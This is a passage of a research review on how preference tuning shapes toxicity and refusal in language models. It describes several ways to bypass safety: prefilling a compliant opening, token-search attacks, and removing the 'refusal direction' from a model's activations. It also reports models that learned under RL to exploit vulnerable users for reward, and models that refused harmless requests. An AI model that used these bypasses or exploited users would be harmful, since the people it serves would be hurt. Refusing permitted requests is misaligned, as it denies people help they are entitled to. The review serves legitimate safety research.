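Errors in the reward change a response's weight exponentially. With $\beta = 0.1$, a sneer that the reward model overrates by 0.3 gets about twenty times the weight it should have. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from tuning on an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of the error, and grows faster when $\beta$ is small. Averaging several reward models removes independent errors, but not errors the models share. The researchers did not test this part of the theory experimentally.

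Suppose the reward model scores one in ten toxic answers to the 95% attack prompt as clean. With $D/\beta = 4$ for the other nine, the toxicity rate falls to 69% instead of 26%. Lowering $\beta$ hardly helps, because the rate stays above 65% however small $\beta$ becomes. At $D/\beta = 4$, about 86% of the remaining toxic answers would be ones the reward model had scored as clean, and a judge that makes the same errors would miss them too.

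Korbak and colleagues warn that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs designed to make them score wrongly, and that a language model can learn to exploit these errors during tuning. Attack prompts are a likely source of such errors because they often look unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

Even a perfect reward model would not solve this problem. The derivation finds the best probabilities for the answers to each prompt separately, but training covers only a finite set of prompts. When an attacker writes a new prompt, the system doesn't use the reward model unless the developer also runs it as a filter. The tuned model's response depends on how well the model generalises from its training prompts, and the formula doesn't describe that generalisation.

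### Harmful answers that never get sampled

The formula boosts a high-reward answer by the same factor whether it was common or extremely rare. But actual reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the model produces during training. If safety training has made harmful answers rare enough, later training may never reinforce them, even if its reward function would favor them.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this idea with 11 instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on conversations with simulated users, and a language model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be. Half of the users wanted harmful or biased responses, such as encouragement to drink, and the other half preferred sound advice. A model could please the first group with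 harmful encouragement, but it could also earn a high reward safely, for example by asking thoughtful questions.

For every prompt, the model wrote five answers and learned from the differences in their rewards. Each run included about 300 prompts from users who wanted the harmful response. If a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, about 200 of those prompts will produce at least one harmful answer. If the rate is 0.5%, about seven will. A model that starts out safer therefore has far fewer opportunities to learn that harmful answers are rewarded.

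A separate language model graded how strongly each answer encouraged harmful behaviour or, in the political setting, agreed with the user's politics. The researchers measured how much higher these grades were for users who wanted such answers, and recorded the largest gap during training. The grades agreed with human ratings almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

In the first setting, where the model acted as a therapy chatbot, larger models were much less likely to exploit vulnerable users (the rank correlation between size and the gap was −0.84). To check whether size was responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, from the Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families, in the same way. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The protection therefore came from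 the chat models' earlier tuning, although the comparison doesn't separate preference tuning from SFT.

The relationship with size reversed in the other two settings. When a general-purpose assistant gave advice on starting a harmful habit, the correlation was +0.81, so larger models exploited users more. When users asked about politics and half of them wanted agreement, the correlation was +0.72, though this result depended more on individual models. The comparison of base and chat models covered only the therapy setting, so the reversal doesn't show that safety training made models worse in the other two.

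The researchers traced the reversal by changing the habit-advice setting one step at a time. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The results approached those of the therapy setting only after they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and made the two groups of users write in the same style. Larger models seem to respond better to clear warnings, but they are also better at detecting when a user is seeking approval and exploiting it.

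The models' initial behaviour did not predict the outcome well. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable gap, yet the 4-billion model later became more exploitative than the two smaller ones. This is partly a limit of sampling, because even 100 harmless answers are compatible with a harmful rate of up to 3%. But the measured probability of harmful answers under each model before training did not explain the reversal either, and scores on jailbreak benchmarks did not predict which models would become exploitative. The starting probabilities matter, but they can't fully explain the outcome.

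Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this protection disappears when a model trains on answers it did not write. They did not test this, but the reasoning is sound. DPO often uses stored pairs of answers from other models. If such a pair marks a harmful answer as the better one, training raises that answer's probability relative to the safe answer, even if the model would almost never have produced the harmful one.

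## How the preference data shape the result

InstructGPT probably produces abusive text on request because its training data put helpfulness first. If so, a tuned model's toxicity may depend mostly on which responses its preference data favor, and much less on whether the developer used RLHF or DPO.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from one SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, and ran DPO separately on each of 14 public preference datasets. Their safety score averages ToxiGen with XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that look similar. The SFT model scored 91.8 out of 100. With 12 of the datasets, the tuned models scored between 89.5 and 93.1. The other two datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers vote on models' answers, and they lowered the score to 67.3 (2023 data) and 58.1 (2024 data).

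The researchers then ran both algorithms on equal amounts of the same data.

| Preference data | Safety after DPO | Safety after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on average, but almost all of the difference came from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets the algorithms were within 0.7 points of each other, while changing the dataset under DPO moved the score by up to 35 points.

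Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers prefer more toxic answers. The combined score of 58 isn't enough to show this, because if the two tests have equal weight, a model with a perfect ToxiGen result and an XSTest score of 16 would have the same average. XSTest penalises a model for answering unsafe requests, even if the answer is polite, and someone who types a harmful request into a public site will probably vote for the model that answers it. The Arena data may therefore have taught the model to comply with harmful requests more than to write abusive text.

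Developers may select preference data without considering toxicity. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) labels open preference datasets for safety but leaves those labels out of its recipe for combining the datasets, because safety did not correlate significantly with performance after training.

### Anthropic's data and no net change in toxicity

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju examined how a general-purpose dataset affects toxicity at each stage of training. They used about 100,000 pairs from the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic, and four base models: Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They first ran SFT on each model with the preferred answers, then ran PPO and DPO separately, each starting from the SFT model.

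To measure toxicity, the researchers asked the models to continue about 1,200 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that readily draw toxic text, and another 1,200 non-toxic ones. Each model wrote five continuations per opening at temperature 0.5, and the researchers calculated expected maximum toxicity from Perspective's scores.

Toxicity rose slightly after SFT, then fell after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible, varied by model and was probably within the margin of error. The pattern was the same with non-toxic openings and when the system prompt asked for rude and toxic language.

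Perspective scored 5.7% of the preferred answers in the training data above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. In one pair, a user asks for bad words to say. The preferred answer begins a list, while the rejected one asks what the user means. The proposed explanation is that SFT teaches the model some toxic answers, and PPO and DPO then reduce toxicity again because the rejected answers are toxic more often than the preferred ones.

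This explanation is weaker for SFT. Imitating the preferred answers would raise toxicity only if those answers were more toxic than what the model would otherwise have written, and Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju don't report that comparison. The rise after SFT was also small enough to be noise.

The figures show that the preference pairs contain little information about toxicity. If toxicity in the two answers were independent, about 13% of pairs would contain exactly one highly toxic answer, and that answer would be the rejected one in about 61% of them. Provocative questions probably tend to draw two toxic answers or none, so fewer pairs would contain exactly one, but it would be rejected in a larger share of them.

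Even so, a weak signal shouldn't leave toxicity unchanged if training reaches its optimum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 61% chance of losing corresponds to a reward gap of 0.44. The DPO runs used $\beta = 0.1$, so the reweighting formula gives

$$\frac{D}{\beta} = \frac{1}{0.1}\log\frac{0.61}{0.39} \approx 4.4$$

That is enough to cut a 20% toxicity rate to about 0.3%. The real models did not come close to this reduction, so the mix of toxic and clean answers can't be the whole explanation. The training conversations differ greatly from the unfinished sentences in the test, so what the models learned about abuse in dialogue may not have carried over.

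Weak training may also have contributed, since the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was fifty times smaller for the two largest models than for Pythia 1.4B. But the smallest model showed no clear change in toxicity either, and all four models changed sharply in other ways. The rate at which they agreed with stereotypes about social groups rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, mostly during SFT. The share of immoral actions they failed to recognise as wrong fell from 57% to about 40%.

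Perspective's 5.7% probably understates how much harm the preferred answers contain. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the answers that Anthropic's workers had preferred in the red-teaming part of the dataset. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, and 43.7% were harmful but preferred because the alternative was worse. Only one researcher read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. Perspective's figure is lower partly because it doesn't measure whether an answer helps with a harmful request. It also covers the helpfulness conversations, which make up roughly three quarters of the full dataset and are often about subjects such as cooking.

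The red-teaming pairs are flawed, but they have a large effect on how models behave in conversation. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small base models with SFT and DPO, first on the helpfulness data alone and then on the full dataset. The refusal rate on unsafe XSTest prompts rose from about 1% or less to between 44% and 63%. However, the study counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and many of the new apologies were for not understanding the question, as in the unhelpful answers that workers had preferred.

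### Pairs chosen for toxicity alone

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used data with a much clearer signal. Each of their 24,576 English pairs has a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt, and the non-toxic one is always preferred. They ran DPO on six models and tested them in 17 languages, with about 1,000 prompts per language designed to elicit toxic text. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity.

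| Model | At least once in 25, before | At least once in 25, after | Average score, before | Average score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.121 | 0.028 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.122 | 0.033 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.150 | 0.062 |

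Both measures fell by more than half for every model, so the improvement doesn't depend on which measure is used. The larger models improved less, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers retrained all the parameters of the two smallest models and, to save memory, less than 2% of the parameters of the others.

The transfer to other languages is more surprising, because earlier studies had found that English training against malicious requests carried over poorly. Li, Yong and Bach trace it to neurons that respond to toxic prompts in many languages, and whose activity DPO reduces in all of them. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in languages that the model represents similarly to English, such as Spanish and Dutch, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. The correlation between this similarity and the fall in toxicity was 0.73. Perspective can score all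 17 languages tested, but it can't score most languages with little written material online, where the transfer would probably be weakest. The researchers also did not measure how much culturally specific abuse declined.

The training also made the models less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose by 13% to 37%, and the larger models' continuations became less varied. The training did not teach the models to refuse. For example, after an opening that threatened gay people with death, the tuned mGPT continued with a bland sentence in the style of a news report.

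This experiment differs from Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju's in more than the share of toxic answers. Its training pairs and its test both give the model a text to continue, and its models had no SFT stage before DPO that might have taught them to imitate toxic answers. The contrast therefore shows that preference tuning can lower toxicity a great deal when the whole dataset is designed to do so, but not how clean a general-purpose dataset would have to be to achieve the same.

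### Using preferences during pretraining

Preference tuning normally starts after a model has learned to imitate abuse. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied preferences during pretraining instead. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, and used Detoxify to score every sentence in the training text. The best of their five methods, conditional training, puts one marker before acceptable sentences and another before toxic ones. The model then learns to predict the marked text,

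$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots)$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th sentence of a document and $c^i$ is its marker. Training maximises this quantity. To get civil text, the developer starts the output with the "acceptable" marker. The model still learns from the toxic sentences, but it learns them as examples of a kind of text that the marker rules out.

Without any other prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one. The researchers also ran ten rounds of automated red teaming, in which InstructGPT wrote new attacks modelled on the ones that had worked best. The conditional model remained much less toxic, by up to a factor of ten. But the conditional model's score rose with every round and showed no sign of levelling off, so a longer search would have found more toxic outputs.

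A different method, which directly lowers the probability of every token in a toxic sentence, was the most robust against these attacks. But it also made the model very poor at predicting the last word of ordinary passages, so some of the robustness may come from damage to the model's general ability.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues then tested whether preferences could be introduced later in training. They took the ordinary model after 50% or 90% of its training and used marked text for the rest. Both versions ended up more toxic than the model trained on marked text from the start, and the one that switched at 90% was the most toxic. The model that started with marked text also saw the most of it, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more feedback.

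The paper also provides little evidence about RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a drift penalty but left it out because it did worse than their supervised methods. They used Detoxify both to label the training text and to score the results, so the improvement may be overstated.

### Toxic text in the pretraining data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing toxic pages from a base model's training text can make later tuning less effective. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the text. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

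Adding 4chan data made the base models more toxic. The toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 31.2 out of 100 without 4chan data and 46.1 with 10% of it. After both versions were tuned on the same general-purpose data, the one with 10% 4chan data scored lower than the one without.

| 4chan share | SFT, ToxiGen | SFT, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
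| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

DPO barely changed the RealToxicityPrompts score when the base model's pretraining data contained no 4chan text, but cut it to less than a third of the base model's score when 4chan text made up 10% of the data. Testing only the first model would have suggested that this preference data does not reduce toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that a model needs enough examples of abuse to represent it separately from other concepts, and that training can then suppress it without disturbing much else.

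The evidence for better resistance to attack is weaker. The researchers ran a token-search attack with 200 harmful requests, and it succeeded on 80% of them against the clean base model and 82% against the one with 10% toxic data. When they steered the models by shifting internal activations away from toxicity as the models generated text, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the steered models is 15 requests out of 200 and could be due to chance. The strongly steered toxic-data model was also worse at predicting ordinary text, so some attacks may have failed because its answers were poor. The researchers did not attack the DPO models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the large gains in the table would hold under red teaming.

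Other work supports cleaning the data. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic text before training and reports a large fall in the models' toxicity, with slightly worse writing and almost no effect on other tasks. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) identifies the training tokens that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence, without any preference data. These results are consistent with the 4chan experiment, whose base models also became less toxic with cleaner text. The disagreement is over whether cleaner training text is still an advantage after preference tuning. Settling it would require training models on cleaned and uncleaned versions of one corpus, giving them the same preference tuning, and testing each with new attacks.

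The main reason for caution about both pretraining experiments is that the models were small. Korbak, Shi and colleagues' models were about a thousandth the size of GPT-3. The Olmo-1B models scored 31% to 33% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing earns 25%. A larger model trained on far more text may learn a clear concept of toxicity even from strictly filtered data, since Mendu and colleagues found that 2.1% of pages in the filtered C4 were still toxic. Adding 4chan posts would then bring more toxicity and little benefit. Li, Chen and colleagues warn against copying their highest proportion of 4chan posts and say that developers should find the right amount by experiment.

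### Differences that the data do and don't explain

The training data probably explain why SFT greatly reduced harmful compliance in Olmo 3 but did not reduce toxicity in Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju's models. Olmo 3's examples included deliberately safe answers, while many of the Anthropic answers were only less harmful than the alternative. Replacing those answers might help DPO too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred answers affects the results far more than that of the rejected ones, although it measures general performance rather than toxicity.

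The source of the answers in the preference pairs may explain why harmful compliance rose again when Olmo 3 went through DPO. *More is Less* (2025) compared sources of pairs for safety training and found that jailbreaks succeeded less often when the model had written both answers itself than when stronger models had written some of them. When the answers come from different models, the model being trained can learn to tell preferred answers from rejected ones by superficial features, without learning what made the rejected ones unsafe. Olmo 3's pairs set a large model's answers against a small model's, which makes this shortcut easy to learn.

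PPO's 12-point advantage on Chatbot Arena suggests that the algorithm still matters when the data are poor. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), DPO became much safer after the researchers removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, though dropping the safe pairs made the model much less helpful. PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time, and DPO came close when the researchers had the SFT model write new answers and a reward model label them. PPO's advantage may therefore come largely from training on the model's own current answers, which would make it partly a difference in data.

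Hawkins and colleagues found that developers' own tuning lowered toxicity in all four model pairs they tested, unlike the tuning in Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju's experiment. Meta trained Llama 2 on proprietary data with additional safety labels, which fits the view that the outcome depends on the preference data, but outsiders can't check this explanation without the data. Two studies measured very different falls in toxicity between Llama 2 7B and its chat version. Both tested the same two models, so the training data can't explain the difference.

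## Refusal as the main change

Tuning cut the toxicity of Llama 2 7B by a third in one test and by a factor of about seventy in another. This would make sense if the chat model had mainly learned to refuse. Refusals bring the toxicity rate close to zero when the model recognises a request it should refuse, but they have no effect when the model treats the prompt as a passage to complete. If so, tuning mostly changes how an answer begins and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour close to the base model's.

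If refusals themselves contain no abuse, the rate of toxic outputs is

$$P(\text{toxic}) = (1-R)\,T$$

where $R$ is the share of prompts the model refuses and $T$ is the toxicity rate among the answers it does give. Suppose a base model never refuses and 30% of its answers are toxic. One way of tuning it raises $R$ to 90% and leaves $T$ at 30%. Another adds no refusals but lowers $T$ to 3%. Both versions have a measured rate of 3%, but an attacker who gets past the refusals of the first version is back at 30%.

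### The first words of an answer

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama 2 7B Chat with its base model on 1,000 instructions. At each token of the chat model's answers, it checked which tokens the base model ranked highest given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to apologies and refusals. Agreement increased as the answer went on. Two models trained with SFT but not preference tuning differed from their base models about as little, so the pattern isn't specific to preference tuning.

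These figures overstate how similar the models are. The base model was continuing the chat model's answer and might never have reached that point by itself. The remaining 7.8% of positions also amounts to about 23 tokens in a 300-token answer, which is enough to turn an insult into an apology.

Tuning only has to make a model start a refusal, because base models can already continue one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 330 harmful instructions and GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate for the Gemma 7B base model from 85.4% to 1.0%.

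To see why this is fragile, split a harmful answer into its opening and the rest:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening})$$

The chance of a harmful answer is the chance that the model begins its response by complying, multiplied by the chance that it then gives harmful content. If tuning cuts the first from 0.7 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.95, the rate of harmful answers falls from 67% to 0.1%. But some systems let users write the start of the model's response, and an attacker who writes a compliant opening would still succeed 95% of the time.

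The same fragility may explain why harmless training can weaken a model's safety. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They repeated the training with a penalty that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's predictions and constrained later tokens much less. With the penalty, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Gemma's rate barely changed under either method, so not every model is this fragile.

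### A direction for refusal

At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations separately over harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activations. In all 13 chat models they tested, with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

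Removing the direction hardly affected other abilities. For the largest models in each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points. If safety tuning had changed everything the model does, it would be harder to remove with so little effect on other abilities.

Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. But removing directions left other components of refusal in place, so describing refusal as a single direction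 is a simplification.

### Base models that refuse

Base models can also start refusals on their own. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted answers that opened with common refusal phrases. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that base models don't reliably use the standard phrases, so the 48% may be too low.

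In two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing the chat version's refusal direction almost eliminated refusals. Tuning had apparently strengthened an existing mechanism. But both models are newer than ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, and may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT answers in their training data.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text that predates ChatGPT, but it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Kissane and colleagues suggest that tuning changed this model's internal workings more than those of the newer models. They also note that LLaMA 1 was generally less capable, which could explain the difference without any influence from ChatGPT.

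One of the authors also tested Pythia 12B, another base model trained on text from before ChatGPT, and found that it refused 13% of harmful requests. With a prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. Ordinary text evidently contains enough examples of assistants declining requests for a base model to imitate them, and the refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt.

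### Base models as a control

Newer base models have had much more chatbot text to learn from. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages and, after correcting for the errors of AI-text detectors, estimated that the share containing AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. Little of this text is likely to consist of refusals. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced a related type of response, chatbots' denials that they are conscious, and found the standard wording almost completely missing from pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for SFT.

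Developers' choices about pretraining data may matter more than leakage from the web. Other readers of Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Qwen2's developers included instruction examples and text from earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024) reports that the Llama 3 8B base model, given no prompt, produces a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer, which it is unlikely to have learned from ordinary web pages. Some researchers deliberately add safety training to pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* uses refusal dialogues, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that its safety-focused pretraining reduced a base model's attack success rate from 9.89% to 1.01% before any SFT.

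A recent base model may therefore already have some of the behaviour that tuning is supposed to add, which would make the measured effect of tuning too small. Comparisons with GPT-3 or Llama 2 are cleaner, because Llama 2's pretraining data end in September 2022. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) recommends OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model for the same reason. But these models are old and weak, so the results may not apply to current ones.

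### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training doesn't teach models to refuse partway through a harmful answer. People who write SFT examples don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no harmful continuations to correct.

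*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that a base model already predicts most of a refusal once it has begun. For a token with probability $p$, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so training on a token that the model already expects with 99% probability changes the model very little. The paper's proof assumes probabilities close to 1, but in the Llama base models it measured, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at roughly 0.5, which leaves about half the signal. Some of the remaining signal must come from the choice between equivalent phrasings, which doesn't affect safety.

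Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the training signal at each position in the answer. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the whole answer, given its first $t$ tokens. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model's parameters $\theta$, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

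The covariance measures how much the choice of token $y_t$ changes the expected harm. Suppose answers that open with a refusal turn out harmful 1% of the time, and those that open with agreement 95% of the time. The opening then almost entirely determines whether the answer is harmful, so later tokens receive almost no training signal. Young concludes that better optimisation can't fix this, because the standard objective doesn't reward changes to the later tokens.

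The argument fits requests for dangerous instructions better than abuse. A slur in the third sentence can make an otherwise polite answer toxic, so later tokens still affect the expected harm. Training against toxic wording should therefore affect tokens further into the text. This may be why DPO on pairs chosen purely for toxicity greatly reduced abuse in 20-token continuations without teaching the models to refuse.

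The preference data may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) finds that the differences between preferred and rejected answers are often concentrated in the early tokens.

### Training models to recover

To test a remedy, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness.

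| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Token search, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Token search, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The improvement came with a small drop in general quality, as the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The first two rows are the least surprising, because the training examples had harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. Token search still succeeded almost a fifth of the time, even though it was designed only to make the model begin agreeably, which this training counters. A search designed to keep the harmful answer going might succeed more often.

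Newer methods also extend the effect of training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and reports that its models suppress unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO models between tokens 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the conversation before committing to a decision. However, overwriting that decision still changes how safe the reply is, so the decision remains a weak point.

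Lyu and colleagues argue that longer refusals are not enough, because a model tends to continue in the same vein and can keep a harmful passage going wherever it begins. They favour training models to recover from any point in an answer. Young proposes adding a reward for recovery at every position, which raises the log-odds of a recovery token by a fixed amount. If the base model had a 1% chance of recovering at some token, raising the log-odds by 5 would increase that chance to 60%.

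Models may already have the information they need to start refusing partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless text more clearly as an answer gets longer, if the researchers insert the template marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

### What happens without refusals

If refusal were the only change, a tuned model whose refusals had been bypassed would be as harmful as its base model. Llama 2 7B Chat comes fairly close. With a harmful opening of 40 tokens, it gave harmful answers 57.0% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the base model without an opening. The base model would probably give harmful answers more often with the same opening, so tuning seems to have changed something beyond the first words.

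Arditi and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Llama 2 70B Chat complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when they removed its refusal direction and used no system prompt. Adding the default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, reduced the rate to 4.4%. The altered model could evidently still follow safety instructions, either by refusing in some other way or by giving harmless answers. Researchers know less about how models produce harmful text once refusal is removed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) examines this question.

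*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* comes closer to measuring $T$, because it scored toxicity only in answers that were not refusals. Further training on the harmless Dolly data made those answers more toxic in GPT-4o-mini. For example, the retrained model threatened to kill a user for voting, while the original model showed no such behaviour. OpenAI's tuning had therefore probably made the model's answers more civil, as well as making it refuse. But part of the rise could have come from the retrained model refusing less and so answering more of the requests that invite abuse.

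Tuned models can also be more toxic than their base models, as InstructGPT was when told to be offensive. Removing refusals can't explain that result, because it would only restore the base model's rate of toxic outputs.

### Plain text continuation

If refusal is the main change, tuning should also make little difference when the task is to finish a sentence, because there is no request to decline. Some results fit this prediction. Llama 2's chat version was no less toxic than its base model on randomly chosen sentence openings, and tuning on Anthropic's preference data produced no net change in toxicity on similar prompts.

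The results for Gemma 2 contradict the prediction. Most of Hawkins and colleagues' prompts were sentence openings, yet tuning cut the model's rate of toxic outputs by nine tenths, and removing its refusals barely raised that rate. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* similarly found that base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to mirror toxic input, and that the tuned versions still did this, but much less.

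The chat template may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Šekrst found that without the template, small tuned models largely went back to describing themselves as their base models do, and that removing the template had a larger effect than any rewording of the question. If the same is true of toxicity, a sentence-completion test without a template partly removes the effect of the tuning it is meant to measure. Gemma 2's improvement would then be even more striking if Hawkins and colleagues used no template.

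Refusal therefore explains much of the fall in harmful compliance, especially for Llama 2, but it can't be the main cause of Gemma 2's low toxicity in continuations.

### Harmless requests and evasive answers

Refusing more often also risks turning away people with legitimate requests. One of XSTest's safe prompts, for example, asks how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% of XSTest's safe prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.44%. The figures were very different in *ORFuzz* (2025), which asked people to judge refusals of harder, template-based prompts that triggered them more effectively. They judged that Llama 3.1 wrongly refused 87% of the prompts and Mistral v0.3 wrongly refused 27%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, where Kissane and colleagues found that chat models refused only 3% of harmless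 requests, no more than base models did.

Mistral's lower rate came with weaker protection. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests.

Context that ought to reassure a model can make it refuse more harmless requests. Small models do this when the prompt mentions a legal setting or invokes legal authority, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). Putting refusals into pretraining doesn't prevent needless refusals either. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a safety-pretrained model that refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, which it called inappropriate, and to design a nappy advertisement, because the product was for children.

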